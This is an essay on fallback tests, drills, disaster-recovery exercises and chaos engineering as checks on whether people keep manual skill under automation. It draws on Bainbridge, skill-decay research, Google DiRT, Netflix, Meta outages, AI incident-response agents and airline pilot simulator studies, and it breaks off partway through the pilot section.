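# Testing whether people can still do the work by hand: drills, disaster-recovery tests and chaos engineering as checks on manual capability

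## What a fallback test checks, and why lost skill stays hidden

A fallback is what an organization does when a system it relies on is unavailable or when staff no longer trust it. Pilots can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. Nurses can chart on paper when the electronic records go down, and grid operators can telephone a substation when the control computers fail. Organizations that automate a task usually keep a fallback, if only as a written plan, and a fallback test checks whether it works. Software companies, airlines, hospitals, power companies, armed forces and banks all run such tests, in very different ways. Offices that hand writing, programming and analysis to AI systems now also face the question of whether their fallbacks work.

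Many fallback tests check only machines. For example, a company shuts off one data center and confirms that a second takes the load. This test is useful, but it doesn't show whether the company's people could do the work if both data centers failed. That depends on manual capability, which is the ability of an organization's people to do a task to a stated standard without the automation that normally does it.

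### Spare system, manual work or a full stop

An organization whose system fails can switch to a spare, do the work by hand, or stop.

Substitution means switching to a spare of the same kind, such as a backup data center or a second AI model from another vendor. It is attractive because staff can carry on much as before. But the spare may share the fault that brought down the original, and each time substitution succeeds, staff go longer without doing the work by hand.

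On Friday, November 13, 2026, shortly after 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio links at US air traffic control centers became unstable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted all departures in the country at 3:54 p.m. and let them resume at 8:15 p.m., according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026). It was the second nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds disrupted 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centers. The network stabilized once the contractor L3Harris blocked two sites, in Texas and Arkansas.

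The cause is still in dispute. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reported that L3Harris blames two types of router that could not work together, while the router's maker had earlier said the device did what its installer configured it to do. The head of the FAA told Congress on December 1 that the trouble came from a new router on a flawed fiber optic line, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026).

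The stop worked as a fallback. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began, and Halldale reports that all of them landed safely. But operators canceled about 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA does not attribute all of those to the stop. A stop also lasts as long as the repair does, and it was not an option for the aircraft already flying. Controllers had to bring those down with the radios and radar feeds that still worked, so even this fallback depended on people handling traffic with less equipment than usual. Nobody found out how many departures they could have handled in that condition.

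During an automation fault at Denver, controllers had to hand flights over to one another manually, a transfer that computers normally carry out. Traffic kept moving, but delays averaged 30 to 45 minutes, according to The Standard's *More than 1800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports*. Manual work usually keeps a service running at a slower pace, but only if the organization's people still know how to do it.

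### Bainbridge's ironies

Safety engineers have long worried about standby equipment such as emergency generators and relief valves. A seized generator looks the same as a working one until the power fails. Engineers therefore use proof tests, which are periodic tests of standby functions whose failure would otherwise stay hidden. Manual capability is also a standby function. While the automation runs, a team that has lost the ability to take over produces the same output as one that still has it.

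*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how people come to be in this position. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from flight decks. She used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one would expect. She argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, but then leave the operator whatever tasks they could not automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

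Taking over a process by hand requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong and unusual actions are necessary, and so ought to be more skilled than average.

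Knowledge also fades without use. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching is a poor replacement for this. Operators also need a feel for what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get it, but someone called by an alarm to a failing process doesn't have that time.

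She observed that the automated plants of 1983 were monitored by former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An organization can therefore lose manual capability because its veterans get out of practice or because they leave. If it checks only for declining skills, it will miss the second kind of loss, since a new hire who never did the work has no skill to lose.

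Bainbridge wanted people to take over only in some failures. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the plant shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, people cannot help, so the process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot build one and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. She saw a role for people when a process has to be kept stable, such as an aircraft in flight, and there is some time to think. To prepare them, she suggested a short spell of hands-on control in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, practice on a simulator. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, a limit that applies to every test described below. Her last irony is that the automated systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

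### How fast skill fades

Bainbridge argued largely from principle and from small studies. Psychologists have since measured skill decay, the decline of a learned skill from lack of use. The best-known review is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 data points from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, summarizes its results and redoes part of the work.

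Researchers measure skill loss in standard deviations, which describe how widely people differ on a task. Someone in the middle of a freshly trained group who loses one standard deviation falls to about that group's 16th percentile. Arthur and colleagues found practically no loss within a day of training. After more than a year without use, the loss was about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (Tatel gives 1.40 in his text and 1.27 in his table). The correlation between time without use and change in performance was −0.51.

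The average loss did not grow steadily with time. It was 1.01 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.03 after six months to a year. The lower figure at one to three months comes from averaging studies that used different tasks, not from skills recovering. Half of the data points covered a week or less, and the figure for more than a year rests on three data points and 275 people.

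The differences between kinds of skill are more useful here than the curve:

| Comparison in Arthur and colleagues (1998) | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mainly cognitive tasks | 1.15 |
| Mainly physical tasks | 0.75 |
| Performance scored on accuracy | 1.02 |
| Performance scored on speed | 0.33 |
| Continuous tasks, such as tracking a target | 1.04 |
| Fixed sequences, such as stripping a rifle | 0.71 |

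The last pair deserves little weight. Earlier reviews had found the reverse, and Arthur and colleagues attributed their result to the makeup of their sample, in which most of the continuous tasks were also cognitive. People who are out of practice may still work at nearly their old pace while making many more mistakes, so a drill that measures only speed will overstate their skill. Most of the work that offices now give to AI is cognitive, and its users care mainly about accuracy, so both comparisons suggest that the skill of doing it by hand should fade faster. This is an extrapolation, though, because the cognitive tasks in the 1998 sample included some that are unlike office work, such as memorizing nonsense syllables.

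Later studies qualify the earlier findings but do not overturn them. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis on physical procedures alone, accuracy fell by 0.13 within a week but by 2.51 after more than a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of his larger analysis, draws on 457 reports. It estimates that accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06, and that people lose half of what they gained in training after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. By contrast, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, Wang's 2010 meta-analysis of workplace training, found an average loss of only 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

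These rates are a weak guide to any particular job. In Tatel's accuracy data, the length of the gap explained about 14% of the real variation between results. The rest came from the task, the training and whatever else differed. People in these studies had also typically just learned the skill, so the curves don't show whether someone with twenty years of practice would keep far more of it. I think this is the best argument for testing people instead of consulting a table of decay rates.

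The same literature also finds that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Tatel describes an early experimenter who taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for more than two years, and then retrained over 11 days. A team that is out of practice may therefore cope with an outage if it has two weeks to relearn the work, but not if it has ten minutes. People also have some sense of their own decline. Military physicians back from deployment had less confidence in the procedures they had rarely performed there. Asking staff how confident they are takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is a weak substitute for a test. A certificate is an even weaker one. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support assessment two years after they had qualified in it.

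### What manual capability consists of

Skill decay research measures individuals, but an organization needs more than skilled individuals. The manual handoffs at Denver required controllers who each knew the procedure, and enough of them, because a job that takes longer by hand needs more people. The controllers also needed tools and documents, such as working phone lines and an up-to-date written method. (Hospitals call their written method for working when electronic records are unavailable a downtime procedure.) Someone needed the authority to switch to manual work and to slow the traffic, and had to be willing to use it. The two facilities also had to coordinate, since a handoff fails if only one side is doing it manually.

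Each of these parts can fail on its own. A company can have several superb programmers who could work without AI, but too few to maintain everything AI has written. A hospital can have capable nurses but no paper forms. Authority is easy to overlook because it requires no upkeep. In the November ground stop, about twenty minutes passed between the first instability and the order to halt departures. The delay could be much longer in an organization where nobody is sure who may give such an order.

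### The kinds of test

Tests differ in how much of this they touch.

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through their response to a scenario, without touching real systems | Gaps in the plan, confusion over who decides | Whether anyone can do the work |
| Failover test | Staff deliberately switch from a main system to its backup | Whether the backup takes the load | Manual skill, since the backup does the task |
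| Fault injection | Engineers cause a failure in a running system and observe the response | Hidden dependencies, slow detection and repair | Faults nobody thought to cause; manual work, if the software recovers by itself |
| Live drill | Staff carry out the fallback on real or simulated work | Skill, tools and coordination in action | Performance at a scale or duration beyond the drill's |
| Withdrawal test | Researchers take away a tool that people have been using and measure how they perform | The size of individual loss, given a baseline or comparison group | Staffing, authority and usually teamwork |
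| AI-off drill | A team does its normal work for a set period without AI | Whether the team can deliver, and how much more slowly | Work that staff quietly postpone until the AI returns |

Chaos engineering, a term from the software industry, is fault injection run as an experiment in which engineers predict the result, limit the harm, and keep a way to stop it.

Almost any format in the table can be run unannounced, meaning that the people taking the test do not know its time or content in advance. With notice, staff can reread the manual and managers can put their best people on the shift, so an announced live drill shows what the organization can do when it has prepared. An unannounced drill comes closer to showing what the people on duty can do on an ordinary day. It also carries more risk, and the precautions that make the risk acceptable tend to keep the drill short.

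Test coverage is an engineering term for the share of possible failures that a test can reveal. A tabletop exercise can reveal many problems with who is authorized to do what, but almost no gaps in skill. A failover test may check the machines thoroughly without checking whether people can do the work. An organization that passes a test of one part is therefore wrong to report that its whole fallback works.

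Practice during a drill also affects the results. If people relearn the task as they go, the drill measures a mixture of what they had kept and what they have just recovered. Tatel makes this complaint about retention research, and it applies to exercises at work too. The first attempt is the informative one, at least for emergencies that allow only one. Relearning is otherwise welcome, because it lets a live drill restore some of the lost skill it reveals, which no tabletop exercise will do.

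An organization ultimately wants to know whether its delegation is reversible, meaning that it can take the work back within a stated time and at a stated level of service. Denver's controllers could take handoffs back with a delay of 30 to 45 minutes, which an airport can plan around. No test could disprove the claim "We could always do it by hand," because it includes neither a time nor a level of service.

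The cases, from software companies to bank supervisors, raise two questions. The first is whether tests reveal lost competence early enough to repair it, while the organization still employs people who can teach the work. That depends partly on how often the tests happen and how fast the skill fades. The second is whether tests that engineers, airlines and navies designed for older machines can show that people are able to take back work from AI, when a second model is nearly always the easier fallback.

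## Google, Netflix and Facebook: causing failures on purpose in software operations

Large internet companies run their services on thousands of computers, and at any moment some of those computers are failing. Software handles most of these failures automatically, detecting when a server has stopped responding and sending its work elsewhere. When the software cannot handle a failure, it alerts the engineer on call, whose turn it is to respond, day or night. That engineer is much like Bainbridge's plant operators, stepping in only after the automation has failed. But unlike a hospital or an airline, a software company can break its own live system on purpose and usually undo the damage within minutes, so it can test its fallbacks often and on the real system.

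### From GameDay to Chaos Monkey

In the early 2000s, Amazon staged large failures for its staff to deal with, in exercises it called GameDay. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, founded a similar program in 2006 called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT. It began with role-playing exercises about catastrophes and natural disasters, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*.

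Netflix began by testing its machines with Chaos Monkey, a program its engineers built around 2011 to switch off randomly chosen servers in the live service. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) dates its public release to July 2012. Servers fail without warning anyway, and making these failures frequent gave Netflix's programmers a strong reason to write software that survives them. In *Chaos Engineering* (2017), Netflix engineers reported that they ran Chaos Monkey continuously on weekdays and, once a month, Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of an entire region of data centers.

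### A DiRT exercise, from planning to repairs

DiRT runs for several days once a year and involves hundreds of people. Krishnan, who was running it at the time, described how it worked in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012).

A technical team designs the major tests and judges the tests that individual teams write for their own services. A second team schedules the tests so that they do not collide. Engineers from several departments review every test in advance, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. Google may first run an untried test in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, but the copy can differ enough from the live system to make the result less realistic. One employee writes a story to go with the disaster, such as one about a zombie attack.

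At first, the program used an imaginary disaster, and teams tested only their own services. Later, the planners took down the main servers that hold Google's source code and found several critical functions that depended on them and had no copy elsewhere. After engineers fixed those, the planners simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by taking down a data center that housed several of the company's internal systems.

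Some teams got around the outage by moving their services onto the computers at their desks. An earthquake would have hit the desks too, so the planners disconnected the headquarters campus in Mountain View. Losing the data center also broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their computers. Nobody could work, so the engineers all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the company's cafes.

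Staff know that DiRT is happening but not what will break. In the latest exercise Krishnan described, the planners took down several groups of servers and some offices without notice. A fictionalized sidebar to her article follows an on-call engineer through one such day. A colleague phones and asks him to restore a database from its backup. He finds the instructions, but one command no longer works as written, and the disk space set aside for the restoration is too small because the database has grown since the instructions were written.

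That afternoon he sees that a data center in Georgia has dropped off the network. An e-mail explains that this is an exercise in which zombies have invaded the data center, but that the network connections really are down. His service automatically moves its traffic elsewhere. The colleague calls again and has him shut down a second data center, because the service is supposed to survive the loss of two. The service barely stays within its limits. He has passed, but he files a report because he thinks the margin was too small.

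To limit harm, a command center staffed mostly by technical experts watches all the tests and reverses any that go wrong. A team can exempt a service that it knows would not survive a test, but Google then counts that service as having failed. Even with these precautions, DiRT has caused accidental outages and in some cases cost Google revenue.

In the sidebar, each problem becomes a report in Google's bug database, tagged as a DiRT finding, and several people track the tagged reports over the following months. The engineer corrects the faulty instructions while the database is still restoring. The disk space problem takes longer because his team has to add it to its quarterly planning. Krishnan thought tests had almost no value if nobody fixed the problems they revealed.

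### What went wrong apart from the machines

Many of the failures Krishnan reported were procedural. During the earthquake exercise, offices elsewhere had to take over the on-call work around the clock. They had people with the right expertise, but alarms could reach them only after someone changed a setting, and the system for changing it was among those affected by the earthquake. An approvals system moved successfully to its backup but was useless there, because everyone who could approve anything or name new approvers was in Mountain View.

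Google also had a written plan for emergency communication. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and the planners learned that the call could hold only 40. In a simulated long power failure, a data center had to buy a six-figure quantity of diesel for its generators without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had a procedure for emergency spending, but the staff did not know where it was. They found an employee who offered to put the fuel on his own credit card.

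The approvals system would have passed a failover test, so the test would have missed all of these problems. DiRT finds such problems because its planners remove machines and also bar key staff, experts and leaders from taking part. In *Disaster Planning*, a chapter on Google's methods, Robinson, Noonan and colleagues explain that response teams often rely on a few individuals who know the organization well, when they should be following set processes. An exercise that includes those individuals doesn't show how the others would manage without them.

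In a 2019 earthquake exercise, Google examined how engineers elsewhere would take control of a service if the local team could not hand it over. In one DiRT test, engineers had to gain emergency access to the company's networks while the normal access controls were down. Google also regularly cuts and restores the power to whole data center buildings, partly to keep its technicians in practice. Robinson and colleagues warn that responding to incidents "isn't like riding a bicycle", because responders lose the skill without routine practice, and they recommend testing at least once a year.

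Still, most of these exercises tested whether people could find a plan, reach one another and get permission. A company can correct such failures fairly quickly, as the jump from one caller to more than 100 suggests. The exercises show much less about whether engineers can diagnose a fault they have never seen, which takes far longer to learn. The database restoration comes closest to a test of manual skill, and the problems it exposed were an out-of-date document and a full disk. Robinson and colleagues advise evaluators to time each stage of a response, but neither they nor Krishnan published such times, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google's engineers were getting better or worse at diagnosis from year to year.

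### A Netflix experiment

Netflix made fault injection resemble a clinical trial. Its engineers set out the method in O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, and *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform that carries it out. The paper's worked example is a service called "bookmarks", which records where each viewer stopped watching a video.

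The engineers begin with the steady state, a measurement of the system in normal operation. Netflix uses the number of videos that customers successfully start each second. This number follows a regular daily pattern that peaks around dinner time, so engineers can compare it with the number at the same hour a week earlier. They care about it more than readings from any one machine because it shows whether customers are getting what they pay for.

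Next they predict that if bookmarks fails, viewers will lose their place in a film but still be able to start one, so the number of videos started should stay the same.

The platform then picks 1% of active users at random for the experiment and another 1% for comparison. In the example, 180 servers normally handle the requests that involve bookmarks. The platform sets up two small copies of that group, with two servers each, and sends the experimental users to one and the comparison users to the other. Every request to bookmarks returns an error for the experimental users only. A separate program then compares the two groups of users statistically. Because they otherwise get the same treatment, any difference too large for chance must come from the fault.

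Several rules limit the harm. The platform receives counts of successful and failed video starts every second, and it ends an experiment early if customers are suffering too much. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect no more than 5% of a region's traffic. They run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are at work to deal with a mishap, and never while Netflix is moving traffic out of a region in trouble. Even with these rules, the Netflix engineers say in their book that some experiments spread beyond the users they had chosen, and that they had to make an emergency stop.

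The experiments revealed mistakes that nobody had noticed in normal operation. In one, the platform delayed a service's responses by about 900 milliseconds. The waiting requests used up all the calling software's capacity to handle work. The software then stopped sending requests to the service for a while and returned a default response every time. In response, the engineers shortened the timeout. Other experiments showed that a service was more important to the business than its owners had intended.

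Passing an experiment could also give false comfort. Basiri and colleagues describe making a service return errors, which the rest of the system handled well. In a later real incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that Netflix's programs use to find one another. The experiment had not tested this type of error, because the platform could produce only one type at each point.

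### Why good results can coincide with less practice

In nearly all of these experiments, Netflix's engineers predict that customers will notice no change. If they are right, no alarm sounds and nobody has to act. As the software gets better at absorbing failures, more experiments end this way and fewer real failures reach an engineer, so good results can coincide with less human practice. A year of passed experiments is therefore no evidence that the engineers could take over. This is not a fault in the method, because its purpose is to stop failures from reaching customers or waking engineers.

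Netflix later automated the experiments as well. At first it asked teams to design experiments for their own services, which would have made them think hard about how those services fail, but only a few teams did so regularly. The central team then wrote a program that chooses experiments, ranks them by how much harm a failure could do and runs them. When an experiment revealed a possible weakness, someone on the central team had to check that it was real, which Basiri and colleagues describe as slow and tedious. The central team probably learned a great deal about how Netflix fails from this work, but the people who owned the services got much less practice.

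Chaos engineering can test people too. In their book, the Netflix engineers count the staff as part of the system. They suggest, for example, removing the chat program that engineers use to coordinate during an outage, to see whether those on call know the backup plan. The monthly regional exercises presumably keep some engineers practiced at redirecting traffic.

One of the method's rules is poorly suited to testing people, however. According to O'Reilly's book, engineers should cause only failures they expect the system to withstand, and should fix known weaknesses before experimenting. This is sensible for software that customers are using, but applied to staff it would exempt the teams whose skills the company doubts. Google's practice of recording an exempted service as a failure works better here, because the doubt is recorded and somebody has to deal with it.

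### Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had a testing program as bold as Google's. It started the program in response to Hurricane Sandy, which knocked out many data centers on the US East Coast in 2012. Facebook's own sites kept running, but its engineers began shutting down entire data centers on purpose, according to a Data Center Knowledge (2016) report on a talk by Jay Parikh, then the company's head of engineering and infrastructure.

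By 2018 Facebook ran two kinds of exercise, according to The Morning Paper's *Maelstrom* (2018). Several times a week, engineers "drained" a data center by moving its user traffic elsewhere. Every quarter they ran a "storm", which tested recovery from the total loss of a data center. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that signs on the walls announced the storms and that even the people who restocked the headquarters kitchens knew about them. Before one drill, the team forgot to tell other offices, and the traffic problems surprised the staff there.

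The outage of October 4, 2021 began during routine maintenance on Facebook's backbone, the private network that links its data centers around the world. According to the detailed account Facebook (2021) published the next day, a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity disconnected the entire backbone instead. Facebook had a tool that checks such commands and stops dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

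An automatic safety rule then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites hold its name servers, which translate a web name into the numerical address of a computer. The sites also announce the routes by which other networks can reach them. A site that loses contact with the data centers withdraws these routes, on the assumption that its own connection is unhealthy. When the backbone went down, every site lost contact at once and withdrew its routes. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. From outside, it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centers at once, according to Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*.

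Facebook's engineers could not reach the network they now had to repair, because their usual remote access ran over it and their separate emergency network was down too. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages also needed the name servers. The company sent engineers to the data centers, where security measures slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by the manager of Meta's reliability team.

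When the backbone came back, power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and restarting every service at once could have caused a surge that damaged equipment or led to new crashes. Facebook's engineers had practiced bringing a whole region back and raising the load gradually during the storm drills, and they restored the services without another widespread failure. Facebook credited the drills with giving them the experience and confidence to do it.

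But Facebook had never run a storm that simulated the loss of the backbone. Its storms took a service, a data center or a region offline, and engineers could still use the rest of the company's network. The outage cut off the engineers' access and many of their tools as well as the service. Google's planners had seen a smaller version of this problem in their earthquake exercise, when engineers could not log in to the computers they needed for the repair.

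The engineers who traveled to the data centers were a manual fallback, and they succeeded. Facebook attributed the delay mainly to getting them inside and into the equipment, and mentioned no lack of skill. It also defended the security measures, arguing that slower recovery from a rare event is worth accepting in exchange for better everyday protection. That may well be right, but the company learned how much slower recovery would be only during the outage. A drill on a few routers with no remote access could have given it an estimate beforehand.

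### Harsher storms, and drills for the engineers

Meta's storms have since become harsher. In June 2026 Meta (2026) described cutting the power to an entire region of data centers without any preparation. Its engineers started with new regions that were not yet in use and copies of live regions, then moved to the smallest live regions, and finally to large ones that held critical storage and AI work. After each cut they waited about as long as they would typically need in a real incident before moving work away from the region.

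These storms still remove one region at a time, and Meta's rules do not allow them to have a lasting effect on any other region. They therefore do not reproduce the conditions of the 2021 outage. Earlier storms also mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta was only beginning to extend the method to regions serving live users.

The work uncovered a problem with restarting after a total power cut. Twine, the software that starts and stops Meta's services, is itself a set of services, so nothing would be running that could start it. Meta's engineers wrote automatic tests to detect circular dependencies like this one, and built a recovery kit to break any that the tests miss.

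*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which a loop of this kind surprised Meta's engineers. A faulty update caused a scheduler, the part of Twine that decides which jobs run where, to stop jobs that should have kept running. One was a data store that the scheduler needed, so the scheduler went down as well. Engineers could not reverse the update in the normal way, because that required a working scheduler.

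Because Meta introduces updates in stages, this one had reached only one data center. The engineers moved its users elsewhere. They worked out which machines had been running the scheduler, copied the right version of the program onto them, and used a recovery tool to start it with the faulty part switched off. The scheduler then restarted everything else.

Meta had programs that tested the recovery tool continuously, but these gave engineers no practice in using it. Major outages are so rare that most engineers hardly ever use the tool, and Lopreiato and colleagues feared that they would make mistakes with it under stress. Meta therefore made regular recovery drills mandatory for its teams. Netflix's automated experiments have no equivalent. Lopreiato and colleagues believe that the incident would have been much worse if engineers had not tried out the recovery process beforehand, although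 they give no results from the drills.

### AI agents take over the diagnosis

Until recently, automation in software operations mostly handled failures that someone had foreseen, and people diagnosed new ones. AI agents are now taking over much of that diagnosis. According to Great Circle (2026), an incident-management consultancy, products marketed as able to do a reliability engineer's job barely existed in mid-2024, but two years later every vendor in the field had one.

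*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google agent called AI Operator that is the first to respond to an alarm. It investigates several possible causes at once, chooses a remedy, waits to see whether the alarm clears, and investigates again if it does not. It acts alone in minor incidents, but an engineer has to approve the remedy for critical operations. Google has run it on thousands of incidents.

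Simpler tools had already shortened the average time to contain an incident. One that suggests a likely cause cut it by 10% in a controlled comparison. Another, which gathers the relevant graphs and records for each incident, cut it by about 44% for the incidents it covers.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when those skills cannot keep up with the volume of work. Google is preparing for AI to quadruple how fast its programmers change code, and people could not review all those changes line by line or repair by hand whatever the changes break. They think engineers should instead design the limits within which agents act and judge how well the agents perform. The argument has some force, since practising a job that nobody could do at the required scale would be a waste.

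Google's design still relies on people who can diagnose a fault. AI Operator hands an incident to an engineer when it cannot find the cause or the incident falls outside its safe limits. Google also gives its engineers a "Red Button" that pauses all the agents during a catastrophic outage. In both situations, people receive the hardest incidents. The agent passes on its notes, which should help if they point toward the actual cause.

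Google also needs human experts to verify the examples it grades its agents against, and those experts must know what a correct diagnosis looks like. So Google's engineers may not need to match the agents on routine incidents, but some of them must be able to solve the incidents that the agents cannot. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe nightly tests of the agents but no tests of the engineers. Their position is also hard to reconcile with the warning from Robinson and colleagues, also at Google, that responders lose their skill without routine practice.

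Alex Palcuie, an engineer who helps keep Anthropic's Claude models running, is more worried. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk published in August 2026, he described using Claude for this work. He now consults Claude before he looks at his monitoring screens, and he considers it superhuman at gathering evidence.

On New Year's Eve, for example, Palcuie asked it about a rise in server errors. It traced the errors to requests with exactly 22 images, found that about 200 accounts were sending them, and then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way. It concluded that the cause was fraud. Palcuie said that on his own he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and not called in the team that handles abuse.

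Claude was much worse at identifying causes. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results from each conversation to avoid recomputing them. When this store fails, the servers must redo a lot of work, and the number of requests on Palcuie's graphs doubles just as the errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. He could write down this pattern for Claude, but he expected it to make the same kind of mistake with others.

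He thought a new colleague would believe Claude's diagnosis at once. He did not believe it himself, because he had been through this outage many times. He had learned the skill that mattered, recognizing a plausible but wrong diagnosis, by doing the work that Claude was now taking over.

Palcuie admitted that he had no answer to what he called the learning problem. An engineer who approves Claude's suggested fix and sees it work may learn nothing from the incident. Experienced engineers get less practice, and junior ones never handle the easy incidents that used to prepare them for the hard ones. Claude also makes newcomers effective sooner. A teammate who had joined two or three months earlier, and had not yet trained for on-call duty, used Claude to find the cause of a crash before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. The incident didn't test whether the teammate could have found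 the cause without Claude.

Palcuie was describing one team and the models of early 2026, and he expects later models to be much better. Better models should make fewer wrong diagnoses, so engineers would have less practice at catching the ones that remain.

InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) summarized a discussion among engineers and vendors that raised similar concerns. One participant cited research in which people did substantially better with correct AI advice, and significantly worse with wrong advice, than they did with none. This fits Palcuie's guess about the new colleague. Uptime Labs, which hosted the discussion and sells simulations and regular practice, recommended both.

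Other companies give the agents varying degrees of freedom. Aires (2026), in *Shift-AI*, describes a team at Mercedes-Benz.io, the carmaker's software arm, that gives agents tools and background knowledge for use during incidents but has not pursued autonomous fixes. Engineers there still make the repairs and get some of the practice that comes from them. Anthropic uses Claude as first responder when the system that builds and tests its code breaks down. The company's *Claude on call*, an article promoting the product, reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. That figure doesn't measure how often the analysis is right.

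Great Circle makes the most specific proposals for keeping diagnostic skill. It proposes that engineers release software by hand at quiet times and troubleshoot by hand during exercises. It also suggests a tabletop exercise in which the AI tools are down and the team must investigate a fault in the live service by hand. The scenario is good, but in a tabletop exercise an engineer can correctly say "I would check the logs" without being able to find the relevant line among millions. A live drill of the same scenario, with a real fault and the AI switched off, would show whether the team can find the fault and how long it takes.

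Neither Palcuie nor Papapanagiotou and colleagues report such a drill. Meta's mandatory drills come closer, but in them engineers practice restarting systems with a recovery tool once they know what is wrong. Anthropic's reliability engineers get some unplanned practice, since part of Palcuie's job is to repair Claude when it is down and cannot help. He did not say how much longer those repairs take.

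## Airline pilots: what simulator experiments found about hand-flying and surprise

Google, Netflix and Meta have published little about how well their engineers diagnose a fault without help. Psychologists have measured airline pilots much more closely. In a flight simulator, they can safely switch off the automation or stage an emergency, then compare pilots on identical flights. Regulators also require regular tests of how airline pilots handle emergencies, so aviation is a good place to study whether passing a regular check means someone is ready.

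An airliner's automation has several layers. The autopilot moves the controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. The flight director calculates which way the pilot should steer and displays it, so a pilot who flies by hand with it on is still following a computer's directions. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and calculates when to turn toward the next point. An alerting system monitors the instruments and engines and warns the pilots of failures.

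### Switching off the automation in steps

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues removed these layers in turn. They recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Each pilot spent about five hours at a NASA simulator center, flying into Memphis, where most had never landed. A second 747 pilot, working with the researchers, did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

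All 16 pilots had practiced flying without an autopilot or flight director in their early training. Eleven still flew at least sometimes with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two practiced with both off.

To test control of the aircraft, the researchers had the pilots fly a programmed route through an arrival, an approach, and a missed approach, in which the pilot climbs away without landing. They counted an error whenever a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale. To save time, they tested fully automatic flight only on the arrival.

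| Errors | Fully automatic | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without flight director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: left or right of the path | | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: above or below the path | | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Approach: speed | | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
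| Approach: altitude | | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' control skills were rusty but largely intact. The few who strayed from the approach path noticed quickly and climbed away, as they should. On the arrival and approach, the differences between conditions could have been due to chance, although with 16 pilots a real difference could easily escape notice. The exception was speed during the missed approach, when a great deal happens at once. Without the flight director, pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 with it. (A sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the counts in its table are clear.)

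The researchers next took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in their careers but none had kept in practice. With beacons, the pilot has to follow the flight's progress closely and reset the equipment at each point along the way, whereas the computer can store the whole route before takeoff.

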